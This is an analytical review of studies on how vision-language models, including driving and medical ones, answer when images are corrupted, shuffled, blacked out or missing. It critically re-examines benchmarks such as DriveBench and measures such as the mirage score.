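The revised paper also tracks the answer to each question as severity increases. The loss of a right answer is temporary if the right answer returns at a higher severity and persistent if it does not. Corrections of wrong answers can likewise be temporary or persistent.

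On questions with temporary losses, uncertainty and calibration error both rose on average in all 13 models. Persistent losses usually followed the same pattern, but Gemma 3 became more certain as its answers became wrong, which is more dangerous for anyone who relies on low confidence as a warning. Persistent losses made up a large share of Qwen2.5-VL's questions. Temporary corrections reduced calibration error, but many models gained little certainty. Persistent corrections were better supported, with several models becoming more confident in the new, correct answer.

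If an answer changes under light fog and changes back under heavier fog, two options probably had similar probabilities, so small disturbances could switch the answer. Loss of evidence alone is hard to reconcile with this pattern, since heavier fog rarely restores what lighter fog concealed.

### When a worse picture gives a higher score

Accuracy rises when corrections outnumber losses (w > r). Xing, Guo and colleagues reported several such gains in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with figures, LLaVA-v1.6 scored 26.5% with clean images, 29.8% with Gaussian noise and 30.7% with fog. On TextVQA's questions about written text, the same model's score fell from 63.8% to 51.5% with defocus blur. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the newest of the three models in the main comparison, didn't improve on any of the accuracy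 benchmarks.

Xing and colleagues propose that degrading an image removes distracting detail and helps a model focus. They measured LLaVA-1.5's attention, which is how much weight the model gives each part of the image when it answers. On ScienceQA, attention generally became more concentrated as the images got worse. But this evidently isn't enough to improve the answers, since accuracy on ScienceQA's picture questions rose only slightly with noise and blur and fell with snow and fog.

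Sui and colleagues give a different explanation. They found that the mildest severity raised accuracy in 28 of 247 combinations of model and corruption. Average calibration error stayed level or rose in 20 of those combinations, and the average RAS was negative in all 28.

A model can become more accurate while its confidence estimates get worse. Suppose it answers 100 questions with clean images, getting 60 right at 80% confidence and 40 wrong at 50% confidence. Its average calibration error is (60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.5)/100, or 0.32. With slightly corrupted images, it gets 61 right at 70% confidence and 39 wrong at 60% confidence. Accuracy rises by one point, but calibration error rises to (61 × 0.3 + 39 × 0.6)/100, or about 0.42, because the model is less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones.

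The counts of changed answers make the gains in BENCH-C look even less meaningful.

| Model and mild corruption | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain, of 849 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-VLM, brightness | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Emu3-Chat, snow | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Idefics3, spatter | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Falcon2-VLM, elastic warping | 69 | 66 | 3 |

The brightness result is the largest gain of the 28. If each of those 69 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Elastic warping changed accuracy by less than half a point, although 135 answers, or 16% of the total, switched between right and wrong.

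The negative RAS values are weaker evidence than they appear because both penalty terms can only lower the score. Random changes that cancel out on average therefore still produce a negative result. In five of the 28 cases, the average RAS was negative even though average uncertainty and average calibration error both fell, which should count as an improvement. The small net gains and the many changes in both directions are better evidence that these improvements are accidental.

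### Changes that leave the evidence intact

Answers can also change when the image isn't corrupted. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images by a few pixels, resized them with padding, and rephrased or translated the questions. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave different answers to a substantial fraction of questions under at least one of these changes.

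In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change, shuffling the answer options in questions about driving scenes. They wrote about 2,700 questions for a benchmark called FutureVQA, each with four options, and gave the models the picture each question was about. In the single-trial test, a model answered each question once. In the multi-trial test, it answered several times with the options in different orders and earned credit only if it was right every time.

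| Model | Single trial (%) | Every trial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 66.1 |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1 | 33.8 |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1 | 29.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 41.8 | 18.7 |

These accuracies also imply a minimum for how often answers changed. If a model gets a question right in one trial and wrong in another, its answer must have changed. That happened on at least a tenth of the questions for GPT-4o and almost a quarter for CogVLM. Switches from one wrong answer to another would add to both figures.

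Chang and colleagues define two measures of the underlying instability. The flip rate is the probability that a random reordering changes the model's top answer, after matching each option to its new position. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities move:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − p̃ₖ|,

where pₖ and p̃ₖ are the probabilities of the same option before and after the shuffle. If a shuffle changes an option's probability from 70% to 50% and another's from 30% to 50%, the distance is 0.2, although neither option has clearly overtaken the other.

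Their explanation of the drops isn't entirely consistent. They first describe them as evidence of shifting probabilities "rather than uniform guessing", but later attribute them largely to random guessing. A simple calculation suggests that guessing explains most of the loss, but not all. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance each time. LLaVA-1.5-7B's single-trial score of 55.1% would then mean it knew about 40% of the answers, and it would get about 40% right in all four trials. Its actual four-trial score was 33.8%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 68%, compared with an actual score of 66.1%. The remaining gap could come from a preference for options in certain positions.

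Chang and colleagues propose repeated, shuffled trials as a test and a training method called FutureAgent as a remedy. The original model first describes a real frame from later in a video. A copy of the model then learns to produce that description from earlier frames alone. Training gives the most weight to the near future, and the copy predicts distant scenes one step at a time. On questions about scenes one to twelve seconds ahead, FutureAgent raised average accuracy from 46.1% to 50.1% for one base model and from 38.6% to 41.4% for another.

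The training improved consistency much less when the model could see the relevant picture. For the stronger base model, the share of single-trial accuracy that remained after shuffling rose from 85.7% to 89.2%. More than half of the apparent improvement in that share comes from a fall in single-trial accuracy, from 73.5% to 72.3%. Accuracy across all trials rose only from 63.5% to 64.0%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the copy can learn to repeat the original model's mistakes, because its training targets come from that model.

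### Consistency needs grounding

A model that ignores the image is perfectly consistent. Two examples are the invented Model A and LLaVA-1.5, which always answers "Going Ahead" in DriveBench. Xie and colleagues found that VLMs often produce plausible answers from general knowledge or cues in the text, especially when the image is degraded or missing.

A low flip rate has the same weakness. Chang and colleagues point out that a model that assigns every option equal probability shows no shift when the options are reordered. If the model breaks ties by a fixed rule, its flip rate is zero. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, two attempts at a four-option question will agree only a quarter of the time.

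Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right on questions where their answers stayed stable, and that the stability of small open models' answers could help predict when much larger commercial models would be correct. But default answers are also stable and can often be right, so the correlation doesn't establish that the models used the images.

A model can rely less on the picture without changing its answer. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, compressed a VLM by storing its weights as 4-bit numbers. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, and accuracy hardly changed. But even when an answer stayed the same, compression could shift the scores for "yes" and "no" toward those the model produced when average image tokens replaced the picture's tokens.

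A test of grounded consistency therefore needs to compare not only clean and foggy pictures but also pictures in which the evidence itself changes. If a green traffic light turns red, for example, the answer should change too.

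## What do driving models answer when their cameras are degraded or black?

In DriveBench (Xie et al., ICCV 2025), six of the twelve models answered multiple-choice questions about nearby road users about as accurately with black images as with clean ones. The other six lost between 17 and 37 percentage points, and five of them did worse than random guessing. Xie and colleagues concluded that vision-language models often answer without relying on the images, but their results support this much better for the first six models than for the other six.

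### How DriveBench works

Xie and colleagues selected 200 keyframes from DriveLM-nuScenes, a dataset of questions and answers about real drives. Each keyframe shows a single moment from six cameras, and the full set comes with 1,261 questions in four tasks.

| Task | A typical question | Number and format |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is this road user going ahead or turning? | 200 multiple-choice, 200 open |
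| Prediction | Which object should the car notice first on its way? | 61 open |
| Planning | Which actions would be safe here? | 600 open |
| Behaviour | How is the car steering, and how fast is it going? | 200 multiple-choice |

Each model answered in 17 settings, with clean pictures, with each of the 15 simulated corruptions, and with every picture replaced by black pixels. DriveBench's 20,498 questions also include 19,237 that mention a corruption or ask about it, which Xie and colleagues wrote to test whether models notice the damage.

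The models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o is a commercial model, nine others are general-purpose open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins had extra training on driving data. The keyframes come from the training split of DriveLM-nuScenes, the dataset that Xie and colleagues used to fine-tune DriveLM-Agent, so its training may have included these scenes.

Multiple-choice answers are scored by accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, also compared the answers to all the questions with reference answers and gave each a "GPT score" from 0 to 100. This score is a rougher measure than accuracy, but it is the main one available for written answers.

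### Choosing among three directions

The multiple-choice perception questions have three options, so random guessing would be about 33% accurate. Always answering "going ahead" would be 50% accurate, because that is the correct answer to half of the questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the middle column is the average of Xie and colleagues' results for the fifteen corruptions.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Black |
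|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.7 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 44.1 | 34.5 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 55.7 | 23.5 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 38.8 | 23.0 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 47.4 | 19.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 17.5 |

Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 always answered "Going Ahead", so they scored exactly 50.0% in all 17 settings. Dolphins scored only 7.0% on clean pictures, so degrading them could not lower its score much, and it scored 9.0% on black ones.

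Some corruptions lowered scores much more than average. Two of the fifteen, camera crash and frame lost, replace some pictures with black ones. Qwen2-VL 72B scored 39.0% and 29.5% on these, but averaged 59.0% on the other thirteen, only a point below its score on clean pictures. Phi-3 was sensitive to a wider range of damage. It scored 33.0% in simulated darkness and 36.0% with bit errors, but 59.0% in rain.

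The main paper's comparison of accuracy on clean and black images omits InternVL2, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent, which all became much less accurate when the images were black. In an earlier version, Xie and colleagues explained that they included only models that beat random guessing on clean images, but InternVL2 and DriveLM-Agent did so on both perception and behaviour questions. With all twelve models included, the claim that models stay accurate without the images looks considerably weaker.

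### What 200 questions can show

A score of 59% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way at the usual 95% level:

1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 200) ≈ 0.068.

GPT-4o's accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 66%. The lower end is barely above the 50% a model would get by always answering "going ahead". Seven models scored between 54.5% and 60.0% with clean pictures, and the test can't reliably rank them.

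Two scores from separate samples of 200 would have to differ by nearly 10 points to rule out chance at the same level. The drops of 17 points or more are well above that threshold, but the changes from clean to black pictures for GPT-4o (up 0.5), Phi-3.5 (up 2.0) and Qwen2-VL 7B (down 2.5) are below it.

Since each model answered the same questions in every setting, comparing its answers question by question could detect smaller differences, but the accuracy scores don't show how many answers changed. GPT-4o got 118 questions right with clean pictures and 119 with black ones. Those totals could result from a single answer changing from wrong to right, or from 81 right answers lost and 82 gained. So GPT-4o may have used the pictures when it had them and guessed about equally well without them. It could have based those guesses on the text of each question, which gives the object's camera and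 position.

The behaviour questions are even harder to interpret. They have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, give or take 6 points. In Xie and colleagues' detailed results, only DriveLM-Agent, Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 13B clearly beat guessing with clean pictures. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean pictures and 24.0% with black ones. It was apparently no better than guessing in either case, so the similar scores are weak evidence about how it uses pictures.

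DriveLM-Agent started with higher behaviour accuracy, which fell from 44.0% to 25.5%. Phi-3.5 rose from 36.5% to 40.0% and LLaVA-1.5 13B from 32.5% to 33.0%, so neither showed any sign of relying on the image.

### When models answer in their own words

Xie and colleagues write that model-judged scores for black pictures are "closely aligned" with those for clean ones across tasks and models. This table covers only prediction and planning because the paper and its supplement give different scores for several models on behaviour questions. Each cell gives the scores for clean, corrupted and black pictures, in that order.

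| Model | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 37.9 / 39.6 / 37.8 | 57.0 / 54.8 / 41.7 |
| InternVL2 | 45.5 / 37.9 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 55.3 / 34.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 37.0 / 37.8 / 24.0 | 34.3 / 35.0 / 38.9 |
| Dolphins | 32.7 / 29.9 / 40.0 | 52.9 / 53.8 / 61.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | 45.1 / 38.2 / 4.9 | 31.9 / 28.4 / 46.3 |
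| Qwen2-VL 72B | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 |

GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on both prediction and planning, and was the only one of the twelve models to stay within five points of its clean score on both tasks. Only three models stayed within that range on prediction, and four on planning. Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 49.35 to 5.57 on prediction, and Phi-3.5, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent also lost more than 35 points on that task.

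Sampling error can't account for losses that large, even with only 61 prediction questions. The margin of error on an average score would be about 13 points even if every answer had scored either 0 or 100. Changes of two or three points, though, mean very little here.

Planning scores probably held up better because general advice suits many scenes. A model can recommend slowing down and checking the surroundings without seeing an image. Prediction questions often require the model to name particular objects, describe them and rank them by importance.

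"Closely aligned" fits the results for corrupted images better, although the averages again hide exceptions. In Xie and colleagues' results for individual corruptions, Phi-3.5's prediction score fell from 45.13 to 9.67 in simulated darkness but rose to 52.16 in rain.

For example, when several models were asked to list the important objects in a scene with some frames missing, GPT-4o listed objects visible in the remaining images, while LLaVA-NeXT and DriveLM-Agent added some that were not visible in any of them. With simulated water on the lens, most models gave general lists that included traffic lights and pedestrians, even though neither was visible.

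Corruption can also add false evidence to an image. When images had motion blur, GPT-4o tended to say that the car was driving fast. Software had added the blur regardless of the car's speed, though the inference would be sensible for a real blurred photograph. In the published example, the answer happened to be correct and received full marks. Inferring speed from the blur is a different error from answering "going ahead" by default, because GPT-4o was using the image.

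### Guesses or refusals?

Refusals don't count as correct answers, so the sharp drops in accuracy could reflect safer behavior. If Qwen2-VL 72B fell to 23.5% on perception because it usually said that it couldn't see anything, it would be safer than GPT-4o, which scored 59.5%.

GPT-4o answered 59.5% of the perception questions correctly when the pictures were black. Those correct answers must be guesses, so it guessed on at least 59.5% of the questions. Qwen2-VL 72B answered only 23.5% correctly, but it could have guessed more often than that, because its wrong answers could be either refusals or incorrect guesses.

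Scores below 33% suggest that the models were not guessing at random. They may have refused to answer, or they may have chosen the same turn every time, which would score about 25% if left and right turns were equally common. Qwen2-VL 72B, InternVL2 and DriveLM-Agent scored close to that. Oryx and Phi-3 scored lower, at 19.0% and 17.5%.

Models can also score below chance when they have a usable picture. On the behaviour questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B got only 10.0% right with clean pictures. InternVL2's accuracy on the same questions fell from 27.5% to 9.0% when software brightened the pictures, a change that gives a model little reason to refuse to answer.

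InternVL2's scores also vary in a way that has little to do with how much a picture shows. On behaviour questions, it scored between 25% and 28% with clean pictures, fog, a camera crash and bit errors, and between 9% and 23.5% with the other twelve corruptions. The word overlap between its planning answers and the reference answers was about 4% in those same four settings and 9–12% in the others. A difference in how the researchers ran the model might explain this grouping better than anything in the pictures.

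With black images, Qwen2-VL 72B scored only 5.57 on prediction, so many of its answers were probably refusals, empty replies or something equally unhelpful. But it still gave planning advice, and its accuracy on behaviour questions rose from 23.0% to 36.5%, so it must have chosen an option on at least 73 of those 200 questions.

Xie and colleagues also quote two answers it gave to questions about black pictures, so it didn't refuse every time. In one, it said that an object was "going ahead" because there were no visible signs of turning. In the other, it said that an object behind the car was probably a pedestrian or something stationary, and advised slowing down or stopping. With the clean picture, it had mistaken this second object, a motorcycle, for a stop sign.

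The model-judged scores are inconclusive because they conflict with the accuracy figures. Under the grading instructions, a correct choice on a perception question earns 50 points. LLaVA-NeXT chose correctly on 34.5% of black pictures, so its average score should have been at least 17, but it was 4.2. InternVL2's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 23.5%, while its average score rose from 46.6 to 52.5. The judge may have given InternVL2 points for saying that the picture was black, or the accuracy calculation may have missed some valid answers.

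Xie and colleagues don't report how many replies chose none of the options, and their maps of the models' answers leave those replies out. They report that models acknowledge corruption only when a prompt mentions it, which makes widespread refusal in the main test less likely. Without the count, though, the low scores are poor evidence of either safe or unsafe behaviour.

### What people could see

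People answered 93.3% of the perception questions correctly with clean pictures and an average of 60.9% with corrupted ones. In fog, their accuracy was 33.3%, no better than random guessing, while GPT-4o scored 61.0%.

Xie and colleagues based this comparison on only 15 of the 200 keyframes. Every human accuracy in their detailed results is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so the clean score is evidently 14 right answers out of 15 and the fog score 5 out of 15. The 95% confidence intervals are about 70–99% for clean images and 15–58% for fog. The drop in fog is therefore hard to dismiss as chance, but people's score in snow, 12 out of 15, can't be statistically distinguished from their clean score.

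Xie and colleagues tried to avoid showing the same keyframe with different corruptions, because people might remember the clearer version. As a result, the scenes probably differed between conditions, which may account for some of the variation in results. Such differences presumably explain why people answered 11 of 15 behaviour questions correctly in rain and 10 with clean pictures.

GPT-4o scored higher than people in fog, but it didn't necessarily see more than they did. If "going ahead" was also the correct answer to about half of the questions people were asked, always giving that answer would have beaten their score too.

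### Easier questions, more frames and another dataset

Before testing the models, Xie and colleagues removed some of the most difficult questions. After examining GPT-4o's mistakes, they excluded scenes in which a turn was apparent only from earlier frames or a small indicator light, or in which another object hid the vehicle. In the earlier version, they said they had favoured cases GPT-4o could interpret correctly, because they took its success as a sign that one frame held enough evidence. They kept some questions that GPT-4o got wrong but people could answer.

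Favouring questions that GPT-4o answered correctly helps to ensure that a wrong answer reflects a failure to use the picture, but it also gives GPT-4o an advantage over the other models. GPT-4o may have guessed some of those answers, and keeping these questions in the test would also help it when the picture was black. How much this matters depends on how many questions were chosen this way.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether a single frame was too little information by giving Qwen2-VL 7B the two previous keyframes as well. Its perception accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.0% with clean pictures and fell from 56.5% to 51.5% with all the frames black. They conclude that their findings still hold, since the model continued to answer many questions correctly without a picture. But the gap between clean and black grew from 2.5 points to 9.5, possibly because the model used the pictures more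 when it could see movement. They tested only clean and black frames because corrupting all the earlier frames would have taken substantial resources.

Xie and colleagues tested four models with five corruptions on a second dataset, BDD-OIA, in which models choose the actions a car should take. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's chosen actions that were correct and the share of all correct actions that it chose.

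| Model | Clean | Snow | Motion blur | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 27.00 | 27.92 | 26.31 | 17.64 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 15.57 | 15.43 | 15.79 | 15.44 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 20.67 | 16.16 | 28.18 | 15.44 |
| Phi-3.5 | 29.09 | 15.66 | 27.71 | 15.44 |

They report that models perform about as well with corrupted images as with clean ones. This is true of both LLaVA models, but Phi-3.5 lost almost half its score in snow. Three models had identical scores with black images, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question. LLaVA-1.6 was already close to that score with clean images. The other three models scored higher with clean images than with black ones, so the images affected their answers on this dataset.

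### From answers to driving

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their main results come from one dataset, mainly because running and grading the models was expensive. Its descriptions of each scene are limited, which makes it harder for the grader to judge whether an answer is safe. They also caution that the results may not apply to newer kinds of VLM or to a wider range of driving conditions.

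DriveBench tests only what models say about driving, which is perhaps its most important limit for road safety. Xie and colleagues leave open whether models that output a path or control commands would behave the same way. The steering test by de Curtò and colleagues, described earlier, gives some newer evidence on this, and its results also varied widely between models.

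## How can a model answer a question about an image it cannot see?

A model can correctly answer a question about an image it cannot see by drawing on general knowledge, clues in the question, patterns in the answer options, benchmark material from its training, or a combination of these.

### General knowledge

Some answers are likely regardless of what the image shows. Medical questions often come with a patient's history, and a productive cough with a fever suggests pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on case questions from the medical journals *JAMA* and *NEJM*, with and without the images. GPT-5's accuracy on 1,141 *JAMA* questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% without the images. On 743 *NEJM* questions, it fell from 80.9% to 67.6%.

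Using the patient's history is reasonable, and a doctor would do the same. But it would be a mistake to treat 86.6% as a measure of how well GPT-5 reads medical images.

### Clues in the question

DriveBench's questions about nearby road users include coordinates, which might help a model guess the answer. To check this, Xie and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL 7B on a second version of the questions, which replaced the coordinates with a red box drawn around the object in the picture. When they blacked out the picture, the box disappeared too. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

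| How the question identifies the object | Clean picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the text | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Red box drawn on the picture | 56.0 | 50.0 |

Xie and colleagues report that without the coordinates or a visible box, the model always answered "Going Ahead", and its score was exactly what that answer would get. With the coordinates, it scored 56.5% on black pictures, about the same as with a clean picture and a drawn box.

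Position can plausibly help because a vehicle in the middle of the front camera's view is often in the same lane and going straight, while one near the edge may be at a junction. Xie and colleagues didn't test which positions led to which answers.

The gap between 50.0% and 56.5% is only 13 questions out of 200, but it is hard to attribute to chance. To score higher than it would by always answering "Going Ahead", a model has to answer "turn left" or "turn right" on some questions. Assuming left and right turns are equally common, a model that picked those questions at random would lose a right answer about half the time and gain one only about a quarter of the time. Its score would therefore fall. The result comes from one small model and one set of questions, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

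### Patterns in the answer options

Gu and colleagues also selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many contained little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. Random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images.

They then replaced some of the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy in per cent.

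| Wrong options replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 33.1 | 69.7 |
| 2 | 29.2 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Irrelevant options made the questions easier with the image, but they removed GPT-5's entire advantage over guessing when the image was missing. That advantage must therefore have come from the original options, possibly because question writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one. For example, if four of five options are skin infections, the fifth is probably wrong.

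Memory could produce the same result. When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", a model that saw it in training could recognise it only by its answer options. Replacing the options would remove that cue as well, so this experiment can't separate memory from inference.

The evidence that models rely on the order of the answer options is weaker. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, and left o4-mini's unchanged. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images when the options were in their original order, because it usually refused to answer.

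### Benchmark material seen in training

Many benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen their questions and answers during training. It may also have learned how a benchmark's questions tend to be worded, which helps even with questions it has never seen. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. Either kind of learning could explain this result.

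They demonstrated the second kind with ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model released about nine months before ReXVQA, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

The model probably did not memorise the answers, because its base model predates the benchmark and the test questions were held out. It must have learned regularities in the text, possibly including an uneven distribution of answers. But it had an advantage in the comparison because it had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA contains patterns a model can exploit, but much weaker evidence that the leading models exploit them.

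### Why training allows it

Training usually rewards a VLM for assigning high probability to the right answer, however it gets there. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model loses by ignoring the image. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best one that uses it, by

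I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose a question has four options and the image always determines the answer. If the wording gives no clue, the image removes 2 bits of uncertainty. If the wording already makes one option 90% likely and the others equally unlikely, the image removes only about 0.63 bits, so training does much less to make the model use it.

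Ordinary training data also pair each question with a suitable image, so they contain no examples of declining to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on such pairs, the share of blank or wrong images that it treated as valid evidence rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Part of that rise may have come from learning to give short answers, because instructing the original model to answer directly raised the share to 89.9%.

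### What MIRAGE measured

Asadi and colleagues call an answer a "mirage" if it describes a non-existent image without expressing doubt. The average rate of over 60% mentioned earlier comes from Phantom-0, their set of 200 open questions on subjects including medicine, satellite pictures, handwriting and art. GPT-5 checked each reply, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

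The invented details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

In a separate test, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from a missing medical image, 200 times for each of five image types. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. This can also happen in practice, because software can record an attachment that never arrives.

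Newer models also answer when they should decline. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with equal numbers of matching images, black images and each of two kinds of wrong image. It reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, but these are percentages of all inputs, including the matching images. Only three-quarters of the inputs were unsuitable, so the models wrongly answered 76% to 100% of the questions they should have declined.

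For their best-known result, Asadi and colleagues compared the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames, using the same prompts each time. Three benchmarks were medical or biological (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for general medicine), and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME).

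On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. It answered 335 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) correctly without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points.

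Telling a model to guess usually lowered its accuracy, but not always. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present, which lets it use patterns it doesn't otherwise use. However, the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so awareness of the missing image wasn't the only difference between the two conditions.

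### Testing the mirage score

The 70–80% figure is an average of mirage scores. If A₁ is a model's accuracy with the image and A₀ its accuracy without it, the mirage score is

M = A₀ / A₁.

The mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options gets about 25% right with or without the image, so its mirage score is about 100%, even though it has found no clues in the text.

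A chance-corrected difference avoids this problem. If c is the accuracy expected from random guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears without the image is

D = (A₁ − A₀) / (A₁ − c).

Suppose two models answer four-option questions, so chance accuracy, c, is 25%. The first scores 40% with images and 25% without, and the second scores 80% and 50%. Both have a mirage score of 62.5% (25/40 and 50/80), even though only the second can answer better than chance from the text alone. Without the images, the first model loses all its above-chance accuracy (15/15), while the second loses about 55% (30/55).

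The correction also makes a large difference to real results. These percentages for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro are calculated from Asadi and colleagues' counts.

| Model | With image | Without image | Mirage score | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 72.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 65.0 |

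Without images, Gemini 3 Pro kept more than half of its raw accuracy but lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy above chance. Correcting for chance makes the finding less dramatic, but it still holds, because all three models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

D's own weakness is that it assumes a model without an image will guess. GPT-4o's refusals on the 175 *NEJM* questions counted as wrong answers and pushed its accuracy well below chance, so D is 163%. A tester needs to count refusals separately before using either measure.

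Chance also affects B-Clean, the remedy Asadi and colleagues propose, which removes every question that at least one tested model answered correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. Three random guessers would remove about 58% of a four-option test (1 − 0.75³), so many of the removed questions may have contained no useful clue. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models on their own collection, it flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while five random guessers would have flagged 69.9%. The models could answer fewer questions correctly than the guessers because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing.

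### Does the model ignore an image it has?

Even a chance-corrected score measures only what a model does without the image. GPT-5 could answer most of the *JAMA* questions from the patient's history, but it may still have examined the images when it had them. If the history and the images point to the same diagnosis, we can't tell from the answer which one the model used. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise notes that when an image is present, a mirage can't be identified from the reply alone.

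The two explanations predict different results when the image changes and the question stays the same. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B blank images, it answered as if the image supported the question in 73.9% of cases. The rate was 37.5% with wrong images from the same field and 23.7% with wrong images from another field. A model that ignored its images would have similar rates for all three. These rates are probably too high, because the automated judge counted more such answers than human annotators did, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between blank and unrelated images.

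A more demanding test pairs each question with two images that require different answers. One answer can't be right for both, so if a model ignores the image, its accuracies on the two versions can't add up to more than 100%. If a model's total is higher, the amount above 100% is the minimum share of questions it answered correctly in both versions, which requires changing its answer.

Gu and colleagues ran such a test on 40 *NEJM* questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the substitutes. They interpret this drop as a failure to revise answers, but GPT-5 must have revised its answer correctly on at least 35% of the questions, because the two scores add up to 135%. The same calculation gives at least 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may sometimes have kept a familiar answer, or, as Gu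 and colleagues acknowledge, the new images may have been harder to interpret.

Pictures that contradict general knowledge produce more systematic mistakes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of familiar subjects, including altered ones such as a puma with five legs. On yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", all five were right about every original picture but averaged only 25.11% on the altered ones. When models had to count the parts, about 75% of their answers matched the familiar number. General knowledge clearly influenced the models strongly, but the pictures still changed about a quarter of the yes-or-no answers, since a model that ignored the pictures and always said yes would have scored 0% on the altered ones.

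In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with altered objects, logos and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their prompts drew attention to what is usually true before asking about the picture, so ordinary questions might produce smaller drops.
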